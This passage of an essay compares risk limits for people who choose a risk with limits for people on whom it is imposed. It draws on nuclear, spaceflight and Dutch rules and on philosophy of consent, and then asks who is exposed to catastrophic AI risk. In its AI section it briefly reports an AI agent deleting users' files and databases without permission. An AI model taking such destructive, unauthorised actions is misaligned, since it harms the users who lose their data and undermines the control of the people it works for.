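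Engineers find it easier to estimate how often a reactor will fail than how many neighbours will die, so regulators also use limits on the reactor itself. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the American limits as less than 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to the reactor core and less than 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. They put France's limit for reactor failure at 1 in 100,000. These limits are the same whether the plant is in a desert or beside a city, so they are a poor measure of the risk to any particular neighbour.

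### Limits on deaths in a single event

A plant can satisfy every limit on individual risk and still threaten a disaster. Suppose that 200,000 people live around a reactor and that an accident once in 20,000 years would kill 200 of them. Each resident's yearly risk is

1/20,000 × 200/200,000 = 1 in 20 million,

a twentieth of the "broadly acceptable" level. But ONR separately limits the risk of accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The basic safety level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the regulatory focus level is 1 in 10 million. This reactor's risk is five times the basic safety level, and it would fail on that ground alone.

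ONR counts deaths on and off the site together in this limit. An operator's death counts the same as a neighbour's, so where the stakes are highest, the rule no longer distinguishes between people who chose the risk and people who did not.

Britain also restricts where a reactor can go by counting the people around it. *Too Close To Home* (2026), an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains the "semi-urban" population criterion, which a national policy statement retained in December 2025. An assessor draws circles around the site at one-kilometre intervals, out to 30 kilometres, and divides them into twelve slices. They then weight the population of each band by the dose that people there would receive in a hypothetical accident if nobody protected them. In unweighted terms, the density must stay below 5,000 people per square kilometre in every slice and below 1,000 in every full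 circle.

A compact town close to the reactor therefore counts for more than the same number of people scattered farther away. Moving the reactor to a less populated site, with the nearest house just as close, would not change the risk to the nearest neighbour, but fewer people would be exposed.

### Rockets and the people who ride in them

American law relies almost entirely on passengers' consent to govern the risks they take on commercial spacecraft. Before a flight, the operator must tell each passenger in writing about the known hazards, warn that there may be unknown ones, and describe the safety record of vehicles that have carried people. It must also say that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The passenger can ask questions and then signs a consent form. Congress has barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) until January 2028 from regulating the design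 or operation of spacecraft to protect the people aboard, except in response to deaths, serious injuries or events that came close to causing them.

For people on the ground, the FAA instead sets numerical limits for each launch. Any member of the public can face at most a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury, and the expected number of such casualties among the public as a whole can be at most 1 in 10,000. If more than 100 people each faced the maximum individual risk, the expected total would exceed the collective limit, so a launch over a populated area has to be much safer for each resident than the individual limit requires.

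There is no participant limit, so the ratio between the two limits cannot be calculated, but actual risks give some idea of the gap. NASA's space shuttle was a government vehicle, but it is one of the few spacecraft with a long record. It lost two crews in 135 missions, or about 1.5 per cent, which is roughly 15,000 times the FAA's limit of one in a million for a bystander. This comparison makes the rule look slightly stricter than it is, because the FAA's limit applies to each launch. A neighbour of a site with 25 launches a year could bear an annual risk of up to 25 in a million, two and a half times the level at which HSE advises against new housing near a chemical plant.

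The FAA has a separate category for people who work at the launch site on something other than the launch and must be there for safety, security or other critical tasks. Their individual risk limit is 1 in 100,000, ten times the ordinary public's. They do not benefit from the launch and did not agree to it, but they have been warned, and clearing them from the site would be costly.

### The Dutch voluntariness factor

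The Dutch civil engineer Han Vrijling and his colleagues tried to put the whole range of activities on one scale. In *Acceptable risk as a basis for design* (1998), they proposed that the acceptable yearly risk of death to an individual should be

β × 1 in 10,000,

where β is a policy factor that rises with voluntariness and direct benefit. They suggested values from 100 down to 0.01.

| Example | Voluntariness and benefit | β | Acceptable yearly risk |
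|---|---|---|---|
| Mountaineering | Completely voluntary, direct benefit | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Motorcycling | Voluntary, direct benefit | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Driving a car | Neutral, direct benefit | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Factory | Involuntary, some benefit | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas station | Involuntary, no benefit | 0.01 | 1 in a million |

β is 10,000 times higher for mountaineering than for the gas station, and 1,000 times higher than for the factory. These ratios aren't directly comparable with Starr's, which was for activities of equal benefit, because the less voluntary activities on this scale also bring less benefit. If the gas station gave its neighbours something they wanted, its β would presumably rise even though they still had no choice. Vrijling and his colleagues also relied on accident statistics, so their scale has many of the same problems as Starr's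 chart.

They used the same β for disasters. For a whole activity across the Netherlands, their rule is

expected deaths a year + 3 × standard deviation < β × 100.

The standard deviation makes the rule stricter for rare, large accidents than for frequent, small ones with the same average toll. For an accident that kills N people with yearly probability p, the expected toll is pN and the standard deviation is about N√p. With β at 0.01 and 100 deaths, the condition becomes

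100p + 300√p < 1,

which allows such an accident about once in 90,000 years. For 1,000 deaths, it allows one in about 9 million years. Ten times the deaths requires a hundredfold lower probability.

Only the bottom of the scale resembles binding law. There, β = 0.01 gives a limit of 1 in a million a year, which is the limit Dutch rules use for homes near hazardous installations. Dutch law does not hold mountaineers to the scale's limit of 1 in 100.

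### The ratios beside Starr's thousand

| Rule or proposal | Participant limit | Public limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, highest tolerable yearly risk of death | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| HSE, "broadly acceptable" yearly risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| ONR draft, yearly risk of death from radiation accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| ONR draft, dose below which inspectors stop pressing | 0.5 mSv (staff not working with radiation) | 0.1 mSv | 5 |
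| British dose limits | 20 mSv | 1 mSv | 20 |
| American dose limits of 1991 | 50 mSv | 1 mSv | 50 |
| FAA, risk of casualty per launch, other site workers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 10 |
| FAA, spacecraft passengers | none | 1 in a million | no value |
| Vrijling and colleagues, full range of β | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 10,000 |

When a rule sets the same kind of numerical limit for workers and the public, the limit for workers is between 1 and 50 times the limit for the public. The only ratio above a thousand comes from a proposal, and that ratio includes differences in benefit.

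Starr measured risk per hour, so a fair comparison requires converting the yearly limits to hourly ones. A worker is exposed for about 2,000 hours a year and a neighbour for up to 8,760, which multiplies each ratio by about 4.4. HSE's ratio rises from 10 to 44, the British dose ratio rises to 88, and the American one rises to 219, all still well below Starr's factor of a thousand.

These ratios also concern workers, whose choice is often constrained. Regulators rarely set numerical limits for skiers or climbers, and a society that sets no limit may tolerate a great deal of risk. The rules therefore allow for a large gap between the risk tolerated in sport and the risk tolerated when it is imposed, but they are a poor precedent for writing a factor of a thousand into a regulation.

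### Is choice the reason for the gap?

Part of the British dose ratio of 20 reflects differences in how long people are exposed and how old they are. A worker who received the full 20 mSv every year for 45 years would accumulate 900 mSv, and a neighbour who received 1 mSv a year for 80 years would accumulate 80 mSv, so the ratio of lifetime doses is about 11. ICRP also estimates that each unit of dose does about a third more harm in a whole population, which includes children, than in adult workers, which reduces the ratio of lifetime risks to about 8. Choice may explain some of that remaining difference, as may pay, training and monitoring.

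Staff at a nuclear site who do not work with radiation offer a way to separate these. Like a reactor technician, an accountant there chose her job and is paid for it. But ONR notes that the code of practice for the radiation regulations expects employers to make it unlikely that she receives more than 1 mSv a year, which is the limit for the public. Her employer therefore has almost no more freedom to expose her than to expose the public, presumably because she has no need to be exposed and has not had the technician's training, dose records and medical checks.

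Pregnancy gives a similar result. Once a radiation worker tells her employer that she is pregnant, the employer must make it unlikely that the fetus will receive more than 1 mSv during the rest of the pregnancy. This applies even if she is as willing as before to do the work. The rule protects the fetus, which cannot choose and may be more sensitive to radiation, so this case supports both explanations.

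The clearest evidence that choice matters by itself comes from the rules for people who look after patients undergoing radiation treatment. British law exempts friends and relatives from the public dose limit of 1 mSv a year if they knowingly and willingly accept exposure while supporting the patient. ICRP recommends planning for no more than about 5 mSv per episode of care. These carers receive no pay or occupational health screening, but agreeing to the exposure raises the dose they may receive. Even this comparison is imperfect, because carers also benefit from helping someone they care about, and the two figures cover different periods.

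Other rules are hard to explain by whether people chose the risk. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing at Lyme Bay on the south coast of England. According to HSE, the authorities then introduced licences for commercial providers of certain adventure activities, although the historic risk of death was low and governments normally reserve licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. Canoeing is voluntary, and an adult who goes climbing with friends needs no licence for the same danger. HSE attributes the controls to society's high expectations of organisations that look after young people.

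Airline and spacecraft passengers both choose to travel, and the safety rules for the two differ far more than any difference in how freely the passengers chose. Regulators expect each failure that would cause a catastrophe on a large airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less, whereas for a spacecraft they require the passengers' signed consent. Airliners carry enormous numbers of ordinary travellers who cannot assess the machine, and the industry has had a century to learn how to make it safe. Congress held off on regulating passenger safety in spacecraft partly to give a new industry time to develop.

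### Why a limit is not consent

Fischhoff objects that limits on individual risk usually ignore what the exposed person gains. His example is a maximum risk of one in a million for somebody who lives at a plant's boundary for 70 years. Such a limit would apply equally to a plant that brings the neighbourhood jobs and one that brings it only smoke. When the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the standards of various institutions, it found no fixed level of risk acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff thinks a uniform level would have been a serious indictment of the regulators, because no reasonable person would want the same level for every technology.

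People also live under limits they never approved and may not know about. ONR's draft would let a neighbour's routine dose rise to five times the old level before inspectors ask for improvements. ONR justifies the new figure by citing the doses that might occur around existing and modern plants and how accurately instruments can measure them. The public could respond to the consultation until 18 September 2026, but ONR did not have to show that the people living beside its sites agreed.

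## Ethical arguments about consent to risk

Past behaviour cannot show what is right, so whether the agreement of a nuclear plant's neighbours should matter is an ethical question. Their agreement could matter morally even if there is no stable ratio between the chosen and imposed risks that people accept.

In an example from Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one person can repair the leak, and he would have a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion just after he finished. The alternative is to release the gas at once, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it. The expected deaths are

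repairman: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

neighbours: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

Anyone who wants to minimise expected deaths must send the repairman in. Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, thinks a rational person could refuse, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Now suppose, going beyond Hansson's example, that the repairman knows the odds and volunteers. The numbers are the same, but most of the objection has gone. (The neighbours have not agreed to anything either, so refusing to send him would not avoid imposing a risk.)

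The usual explanation for the difference is autonomy, a person's authority over her own life and body. An old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria* ("no wrong is done to the willing"), expresses the same idea. A surgeon who opens a patient's abdomen against her will is assaulting her, even if the same incision would have been treatment with her permission.

Autonomy also explains why people have less freedom to take risks that endanger others. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, the American legal scholar Gregory Keating imagines a man who would enjoy the risk of climbing K2 but hates exertion, so he fits his car with an external petrol tank that could make even a minor collision fatal. His preferences would more or less settle whether he may take such a risk on the mountain, but not on the road, where he would also endanger other drivers.

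However, the maxim that consent removes a complaint does not imply that everyone who has not consented has one. For example, a person can walk down a street without asking the other pedestrians for permission, and they have no complaint. The case for a stricter limit on imposed risk therefore also requires the premise that people have a right not to be put in danger without their agreement or some other good justification.

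### What makes consent valid

The most developed rules about consent come from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, they replaced an older ethos of trusting the doctor to know best. In research, the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Consent to a risk of death plausibly requires at least information, a real alternative and the power to withdraw.

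To consent to a risk, a person has to know roughly what could happen and how likely it is. Keating describes a hospital technologist named Green, who wore up to 40 pairs of latex gloves per shift and developed a severe allergy and asthma. Doctors did not know that latex allergy was possible when she became sensitised, although evidence at her trial put its frequency among American health workers at 5 to 17 per cent. She chose the job and put on the gloves herself, but she can't have consented to a danger that nobody could have told her about. The Wisconsin court found for her because an ordinary user would not have expected the gloves to be so dangerous.

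Requiring people to know the exact figures before they can consent to a risk would be too strict. Hardly any skiers know the death rate per visit, but nearly all know that people occasionally die skiing. Consent is invalid when people don't know something that would have changed their decision, or are unaware of a whole kind of danger. A boxer who agrees to take punches, for example, hasn't agreed to fight an opponent with a piece of iron in his glove.

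A real alternative is one a person could take without losing something she reasonably needs. A worker who can refuse a dangerous task only by losing the family's income has an alternative, but, like a robbery victim's, it isn't a real one. It is much harder to say how good an alternative has to be, and most disputes about whether a risk is voluntary are about this question.

The power to withdraw matters because people learn more about a risk once they are living with it. A volunteer in a drug trial can leave after the first bad headache. Someone who agreed to live beside a plant ten years ago may now have a child, or have read about an accident at a similar plant, so her old agreement is weak evidence of what she would accept today. If the risk is a fatal accident, she can withdraw only before it happens. If the harm develops slowly, as with a cancer from an old exposure, it may be too late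 to prevent by the time she has a reason to leave.

These conditions are stricter than the definition of "voluntary" in accident statistics, which covers even smokers who started before they could have known the danger.

### Voluntariness as a matter of degree

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that risks divide neatly into voluntary and involuntary. In *Bad Deaths*, Sunstein (1997) reports that people will pay a premium to avoid deaths that are especially dreaded, uncontrollable, involuntary or unfairly distributed. But he thinks some of these judgments rest on confusion and selective attention. In his view, people face few causes of death wholly involuntarily, and the issue is how much it would cost to control them.

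Three examples illustrate what follows from this. A commuter drives to work because the bus would take an extra hour a day. If he works 220 days a year and values his time at £10 an hour, the bus would cost him £2,200 a year. A miner would earn £8,000 a year less in the safest job available. A resident near an airport could move away from the flight path, but it would cost her £15,000, or £1,500 a year over ten years. These figures and the risks below are invented.

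| Person | Yearly cost of avoiding the risk | Yearly risk avoided | Cost per one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | £2,200 | 40 in a million | £55 |
| Miner | £8,000 | 200 in a million | £40 |
| Airport resident | £1,500 | 1 in a million | £1,500 |

The resident's risk is the least voluntary by a wide margin in the last column, even though it is the smallest and she would pay the least to escape it. The miner's risk looks the most voluntary, which is hard to accept if £8,000 is a third of his wage and he would lose his house without it. The commuter, by contrast, might lose only an hour of television. A price per unit of risk leaves out how much hardship the price would cause, so it can't be all that people mean by "voluntary".

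How the resident came to be exposed also matters. If she bought her house cheaply because of the planes, she has already received something for the risk. If the airport moved the flight path over her roof after she bought it, she received nothing and the house is probably worth less, even though moving might cost her the same as in the first case.

At a value of £2 million per death prevented, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death is worth £2, so all three people would sensibly stay where they are. Their staying shows only that leaving would be worse for them than bearing the risk. It would be odd for the airport to treat this as permission, especially since its own decisions helped to make leaving the resident's only way to avoid the risk.

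Sunstein is right that calling a risk voluntary or involuntary often hides a judgment about cost. A rule with one limit for participants and another for the public will misclassify some people near the boundary, but so do most legal categories. For example, the law sets a fixed age of adulthood even though people mature gradually.

Sunstein also thinks that some bad deaths deserve special attention, including those that greatly harm other people. His view therefore allows for treating the resident differently from the commuter, but the reason would be that someone else is creating her risk.

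### If every risk needed permission

In a 2024 article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, the philosopher Smith discusses a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson in which A exposes B to a risk and B escapes unharmed. Smith thinks that punishing A, perhaps severely, would be legitimate unless A had a strong reason or excuse. But since A did B no harm, it isn't obvious which of B's rights A infringed. The simplest answer, which Smith calls the Risk Thesis, is that we have a right not to be subjected to a risk of harm as well as a right not to be harmed.

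The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, as summarised in Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012), disputes that a mere risk makes the exposed person worse off. Suppose a toxin in workplace air makes about a quarter of exposed men seriously ill. Each man either has the characteristics that will make him ill or does not, so the 25 per cent describes how common illness is in the group and reflects our ignorance about which members will fall ill. On this view, the risk is not a separate injury to those who stay healthy. Perry nevertheless thinks imposing it can infringe their rights, because people have an interest in the security of their more basic interests.

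A right against all risk would forbid almost everything. If Hansson could veto every risk to himself, nobody could drive in Stockholm without his permission. Other residents could stop him from heating his house with coal, because the smoke might harm them. Everyone could block everyone else, and Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". The philosopher Sune Holm calls this the Paralysis Problem in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*.

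One solution is to say that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with this. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick 1974) defends a strong theory of rights, on which no person or group may do certain things to an individual. As Hansson reports, Nozick pointed out that in this tradition stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. A theory that sets no minimum size for a harm that is certain to happen can't easily justify a minimum size for a probability.

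Hansson concedes that a small chance of a large harm need not count the same as a small harm. But he worries that a theory of rights provides no way to set the threshold above which a risk infringes someone's rights, so it has to come from elsewhere. Small risks also add up. If a thousand factories each expose a resident to a yearly risk of one in a million, and the threshold for each is two in a million, none of them infringes her rights. Yet her total yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000, ten times what HSE tolerates for the public.

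A threshold also takes no account of why someone imposes the risk. An ambulance driver and a teenager showing off to his friends might endanger a pedestrian equally, but only the ambulance driver has a good reason. Steigleder therefore proposes a right not to be exposed to relevant risks "without sufficient reasons", together with a right, within limits, to act in ways that create risks. In his view, people must be free to create some risks, because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much. Other risks need a special justification, because general permission would do too much damage to other people's well-being. This fits ordinary judgments well, but much of the difficulty now lies in deciding what counts as a sufficient reason.

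Thomson distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. A person infringes a right by doing what it protects against, but violates it only if doing so is wrong. Steigleder's example is using somebody's property without permission in order to save a life. In the same way, the ambulance driver could infringe the pedestrian's right without violating it. So a theory can include a right against even small risks without implying that every journey is wrong.

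### Paying for the risk

If an infringement can be permissible, the person who commits it may still owe something. Holm considers the idea that every infringement of a right creates a duty to compensate. Suppose that a motorist's driving has a yearly chance of 10 in a million of killing someone else in a city of 100,000. At £2 million per death, he owes

0.00001 × £2,000,000 = £20,

or a fiftieth of a penny to each resident. Nobody would bother to collect it, and if most residents also drive, the debts largely cancel. The obvious alternative is to compensate only the people who get hurt, which is roughly what liability insurance does. This works for a broken leg. It does nothing for a person who dies, although it may help her family.

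Nozick asked why a society should ever prohibit an act instead of letting people do it and compensate their victims. Part of his answer was fear. If anyone may break a stranger's arm as long as he pays for the damage, everyone has to worry about it, and people whose arms are never broken get no compensation for their worry. This is a good reason to prohibit frightening acts, but a weaker reason to prohibit secret risks, because people can't fear a risk they don't know about, even though secrecy hardly makes it more acceptable.

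In Nozick's theory, compensation can also go to the person who creates the risk. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he allowed a dominant protection agency, a kind of private police force, to stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights because their methods put others at risk, but held that the outsiders were then owed compensation. So if a town closes a workshop that might explode but never has, it may owe the owner compensation. Compensation makes sense if the ban takes away an ordinary way of living, but less sense if the owner could have bought a safer boiler.

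### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from the position that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what can override that right. Total benefits that exceed total risks can't be enough, because one person might get all the benefit and another all the risk. But requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it is too strict. It would ban a stranger from driving through Stockholm, because Hansson gains nothing from the drive.

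His solution is to look at the exchange as a whole. Other people may expose him to the risks of their driving because he may do the same to them, and they are all better off with cars than without. The risks need not be of the same kind. One factory might pollute the air of people who don't use its product. If those people use the product of a second factory, whose neighbours buy from the first, each group bears a risk that benefits the other.

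A mutually beneficial system can still be very unfair. Hansson describes a society in which the upper class leads a protected life while the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore adds a requirement of justice, under which a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

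This seems the best answer to paralysis, because it permits driving without treating a pedestrian's death as justified by other people's convenience. But it is vague about who decides whether the system is to the exposed person's advantage. If she decides, someone who dreads cars enough can again veto driving. If a regulator decides, the regulator may be right about her interests, but she still has not consented.

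Hansson's rule also suggests why an ethical case for stricter limits on imposed risk doesn't need a stable ratio between those limits and the ones for voluntary risk. A climber may take any risk to himself that he thinks worthwhile, even a very large one. Someone imposing a risk has to show that the arrangement is good for each exposed person and fair to her. These are different tests, so there is no reason to expect the resulting limits to differ by a fixed factor such as ten or a thousand. The limit for imposed risk will usually be lower, because people differ in what they value and the arrangement has to be good even for those who gain little.

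### Is a death equally bad however the risk arose?

A welfare economist can object that none of this makes a neighbour's death worse than a skier's, since both lose the rest of their lives. Suppose a regulator spends £10 million to prevent one death beside a chemical plant when the same money would have prevented five on the roads. Four more people die as a result, and the economist would say that these extra deaths are not justified by the fact that the plant's neighbour had not chosen her risk.

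The economist can still treat the plant and the ski slope differently in some respects. A skier weighs the danger against her own enjoyment, so there is usually little reason to interfere. The plant's owner does not bear the neighbours' risk, and may spend too little on safety unless he is required to spend more. Economists call this kind of effect on others an externality. It is a reason to regulate the plant and not the skier, but not a reason to spend more on preventing one death than the other.

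Keating replies that the calculation treats a society as though it were one person. A car buyer can sensibly weigh the price of a collision-avoidance system against the protection it gives because she both pays for it and is protected by it. But if one group gets the benefit and another suffers the deaths, the first group's gain does not make up for the second group's loss.

The difference is clearest with small benefits. Using Keating's illustrative value of $5 million for a life, imagine a product that saves each of 10 million people a dollar's worth of trouble and kills one bystander. The benefit is

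10,000,000 × $1 = $10 million,

which is twice the cost, so cost-benefit analysis favours the product. Keating (2005), in *Pricelessness and Life*, argues that it is unfair to put anyone's life in significant danger for trivial gains to others. There has to be something comparably valuable at stake.

This rests on an argument about autonomy. Keating understands serious physical harm as the impairment of normal human powers, such as walking or seeing. Losing these powers usually gets in the way of whatever a person wants from life. The value of a benefit depends much more on the individual. Extraordinary hand-eye coordination is indispensable to an elite tennis player but of little use to a law professor. Keating therefore gives avoiding harm priority over providing benefits, even if an economist would assign both the same dollar value. This view also fits ordinary morality, which allows a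 businessman to bankrupt a rival in fair competition but not to break his finger, even though the rival might prefer the broken finger.

The priority matters most when the harm is irreparable. Keating contrasts death with the damage in *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 American case in which a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and battered it. The ship's owner could save the ship first and pay to repair the dock afterwards. Nobody can compensate a dead person, so the terms have to be fair before the risk is taken.

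This is a good answer to trading lives for convenience. It works less well when the money would otherwise save other lives, as in the roads example, because there is serious harm on both sides. It is also hard to say which goods are comparable to a life. Keating quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi on the Mont Blanc tunnel, which shortened the journey from Rome to Paris although planners could expect about one man to die for every kilometre. The tunnel is 11.6 kilometres long, so they could expect about twelve deaths. One could call the benefit a few hours of convenience or the economic integration of a continent, and Keating's test might give a different answer for each.

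Keating defends American rules that require firms to reduce significant risks as far as is "feasible", meaning as far as they can without threatening the activity's survival. He admits that this gives the market a large role. An activity may survive because many people will pay a little for something trivial, and if it couldn't survive the cost of becoming safer, the rule allows it to remain dangerous. Keating regards this as a powerful challenge to his position.

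His argument also isn't mainly about consent. The feasibility standard is most common in workplace safety, where it protects people who took the job. On his account, the neighbour differs from these workers because other people get most of the benefit from her risk. Her authority over her own body and the unfairness of the exchange are therefore two separate reasons for a stricter limit on imposed risk. Paying her generously might address the unfairness, but if nobody asked her, the objection based on her authority would remain.

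### Individual, hypothetical and collective consent

Individual consent can justify very large risks, because the person deciding is the one who may die. American rules for spacecraft passengers are based on such consent. English law, however, limits what consent can permit. A patient can agree to an operation that will probably kill her if it is her best chance, but her consent would not make it lawful for the surgeon to kill her deliberately.

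Nobody can compensate a person after her death, so any payment has to come earlier and be for the risk itself. If a death is valued at £2 million, a plant could offer each neighbour £20 a year to bear a risk of 10 in a million. If a neighbour agrees and later dies, her family can't say that the plant exposed her to the risk without paying. But some people would refuse any sum. Building the plant anyway and posting them a cheque would impose both the risk and the price on them.

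In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) thought consent was the most promising way to justify centralized decisions that impose risks, but accepted that actual consent is impossible to obtain from large numbers of people. He proposed looking at other kinds of consent, including what a reasonable person would agree to. He described three models of consent, and the more a model could justify, the more controversial it was.

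In an emergency, a surgeon relies on hypothetical consent to operate on an unconscious stranger, who would surely have agreed. The philosopher David Enoch still finds it puzzling that an agreement nobody made could change what is permissible. He suggests that hypothetical consent helps keep a person's life in line with her deepest commitments, which is one part of autonomy, but does not respect her sovereignty, her right to have the final say. If so, it is a reasonable substitute for actual consent when she can't answer, a poor one when she could answer but nobody has asked, and useless once she has said no.

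There is also the problem of what people would agree to. Imagine a plant that gives each of a million people £5 a year and exposes 100 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000. Someone who doesn't know which of the million she will be has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of being a neighbour, so her own risk is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million.

If a death is valued at £2 million, that risk is worth 20 pence, and she would happily accept it for £5. Someone who judges the arrangement by its worst possible outcome would refuse, because she might be the neighbour who dies. By the same rule, she would also have to refuse to let anybody drive. Hansson notes that philosophers have found no single rule for such choices that everyone would accept. He argues that if we assume all the imagined people use the same rule, the rule determines the result and their agreement adds nothing.

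Contractualists test a principle by asking whether each person affected could reasonably reject it, so they don't average the neighbours with everyone else. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, says this approach seems well placed to explain why it can be reasonable to accept a risk of a harm that nobody could reasonably inflict directly. The test would probably allow a small risk from ambulances, but it would not allow the neighbours' 1 in 1,000 risk, because each neighbour faces a serious danger to her life and nobody on the other side has more than £5 at stake.

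Fischhoff similarly would call a technology acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Since regulators can't ask everyone, he thinks they can at best learn which trade-offs most people would accept if they understood them. But relying on what most people would accept leaves out unusual people, such as those with weak lungs or a particular dread of radiation, whom his principle was supposed to protect.

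Collective consent is real, unlike hypothetical consent, because people vote on the decision or elect the officials who make it. Fischhoff observes that people legitimately care as much about how a decision is made as about what is decided. A vote also gives opponents a chance to persuade others, and a later vote can reverse the decision. But Hansson's *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) argues that informed consent, which doctors seek from individual patients, is inadequate for groups that planners or engineers deal with collectively. Unlike a patient who refuses an operation, a resident who votes against a plant is still exposed to its risks if the majority approves it.

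Losing a vote is no great injustice when the risk is small and the voters share it. If a town of 10,000 votes to keep its roads open to lorries, the losers bear about the same danger as the winners. The injustice is greater if 9,900 people vote to put a dangerous plant beside the other 100. Those 100 have a say, but the majority is mostly risking other people's lives. Young children and people just across the town boundary have no vote at all.

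Democratic decisions can therefore justify imposing a good deal of risk, as long as each person's risk has a limit that the majority can't raise for its own benefit. If the risk stays within that limit, a town can reasonably decide that it wants the plant and expect the losing side to put up with it. But a vote by the people who gain is a weak justification for exceeding the limit, because the right they would be waiving belongs to the people who might die.

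## Who is exposed to catastrophic AI risk, and whether they agreed to it

Someone who uses an AI product takes on some risks by using it and can avoid them by stopping. An AI catastrophe, however, could kill people whether or not they have ever used AI. Whether people have agreed to "AI risk" therefore depends on which kind of risk is meant.

### Risks that come with the product

A chatbot may give its user bad medical advice, or a self-driving taxi may crash with a passenger inside. AI agents, which carry out computer tasks without a person directing each step, can also do damage. According to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), software developers reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. The summary, which is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view,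 also states that OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand.

The developers' risk was mostly voluntary. They could have made backups, kept the model away from important files or written the code themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which is responsible for the Australian government's cyber security, advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review what the agents do. Someone who follows this advice removes most of the danger. An employee whose manager requires them to use the tool has less choice.

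Products can also hurt people who don't use them. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. But a pedestrian's risk from such cars at least depends on how many of them drive where she walks.

### Why giving up AI barely helps

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everybody in the coming decades. A user who cancels her subscription still faces a 1 per cent chance. One could object that her money helps to pay for the dangerous research, so imagine that the risk is exactly proportional to the number of users and that there are a billion of them. By leaving, she lowers her own risk by

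0.01 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 billion.

A skier can eliminate her risk of dying on the slopes by giving up skiing, but an AI user who cancels her subscription barely reduces her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. One lost subscription has little effect on developers, who can also pay for research with investors' money. Subscribers therefore face practically the same catastrophic risk as people who never subscribed.

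Under the same assumption, the risk would halve if half of the users left together. No single user can make that happen, so joining a boycott is more like voting than like taking a personal safety precaution.

An AI catastrophe would not necessarily kill everyone. In a pandemic engineered with AI's help, or a long power failure after a cyberattack, people's chances of survival would depend on their health, savings and location. A pensioner who needs an oxygen machine at home is in more danger from a power failure than a healthy programmer who uses AI all day, and her danger has almost nothing to do with whether she uses AI herself.

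### From developers to non-users

The people who run AI companies know about the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It also reports that Elon Musk of xAI has described AI as a fundamental risk to civilisation and indicated that he takes part in the AI race because he believes it would happen without him.

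If Musk is right, his own exposure is partly involuntary, because closing his company would not make him safe. But he still has far more influence over the risk than almost anyone else, since he can slow his company down, spend more on safeguards or seek an agreement with his rivals. Being unable to escape a risk doesn't entitle anyone to add to it, and if Musk has accepted the risk, he has done so only for himself.

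Employees have less influence but a good deal of information. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). An employee who believes the median figure and keeps working may have accepted the risk, or may think that resigning would change nothing. An AI researcher who resigns still faces almost all of the risk, unlike a miner, who can escape the dangers of the mine by quitting.

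Investors in an AI company can sell their shares, but the sale doesn't change the buyer's or the seller's exposure to catastrophic AI risk. Some don't know they are investors, because a pension fund bought the shares for them. A venture capitalist who helped found the company is in a very different position, because the company might not have existed without her money.

| Group | What its members can decide | Effect of one person leaving on his or her own risk | Position on the scale |
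|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | What to build, how fast and with what safeguards | Possibly some, if rivals also slow down | Most voluntary |
| Employees | Where to work and sometimes what to build | Usually almost none | Mixed |
| Investors | What to fund | Almost none, except for large early backers | Mixed |
| Users | Whether to use a product | Practically none | Largely involuntary |
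| Non-users | Nothing about the product | They have nothing to leave | Involuntary |

If exposure is voluntary only when a person can avoid it without unbearable hardship, nearly everyone in the table is exposed involuntarily. The groups differ more in whether they create the risk and how they benefit. Developers and investors may become extremely rich. Users get a useful product, and non-users may get better medicines or nothing.

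Non-users are also the largest group by far. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 per cent of the world's population used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in the second half of 2025. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that leaves

8.2 billion × (1 − 0.163) = 6.9 billion non-users.

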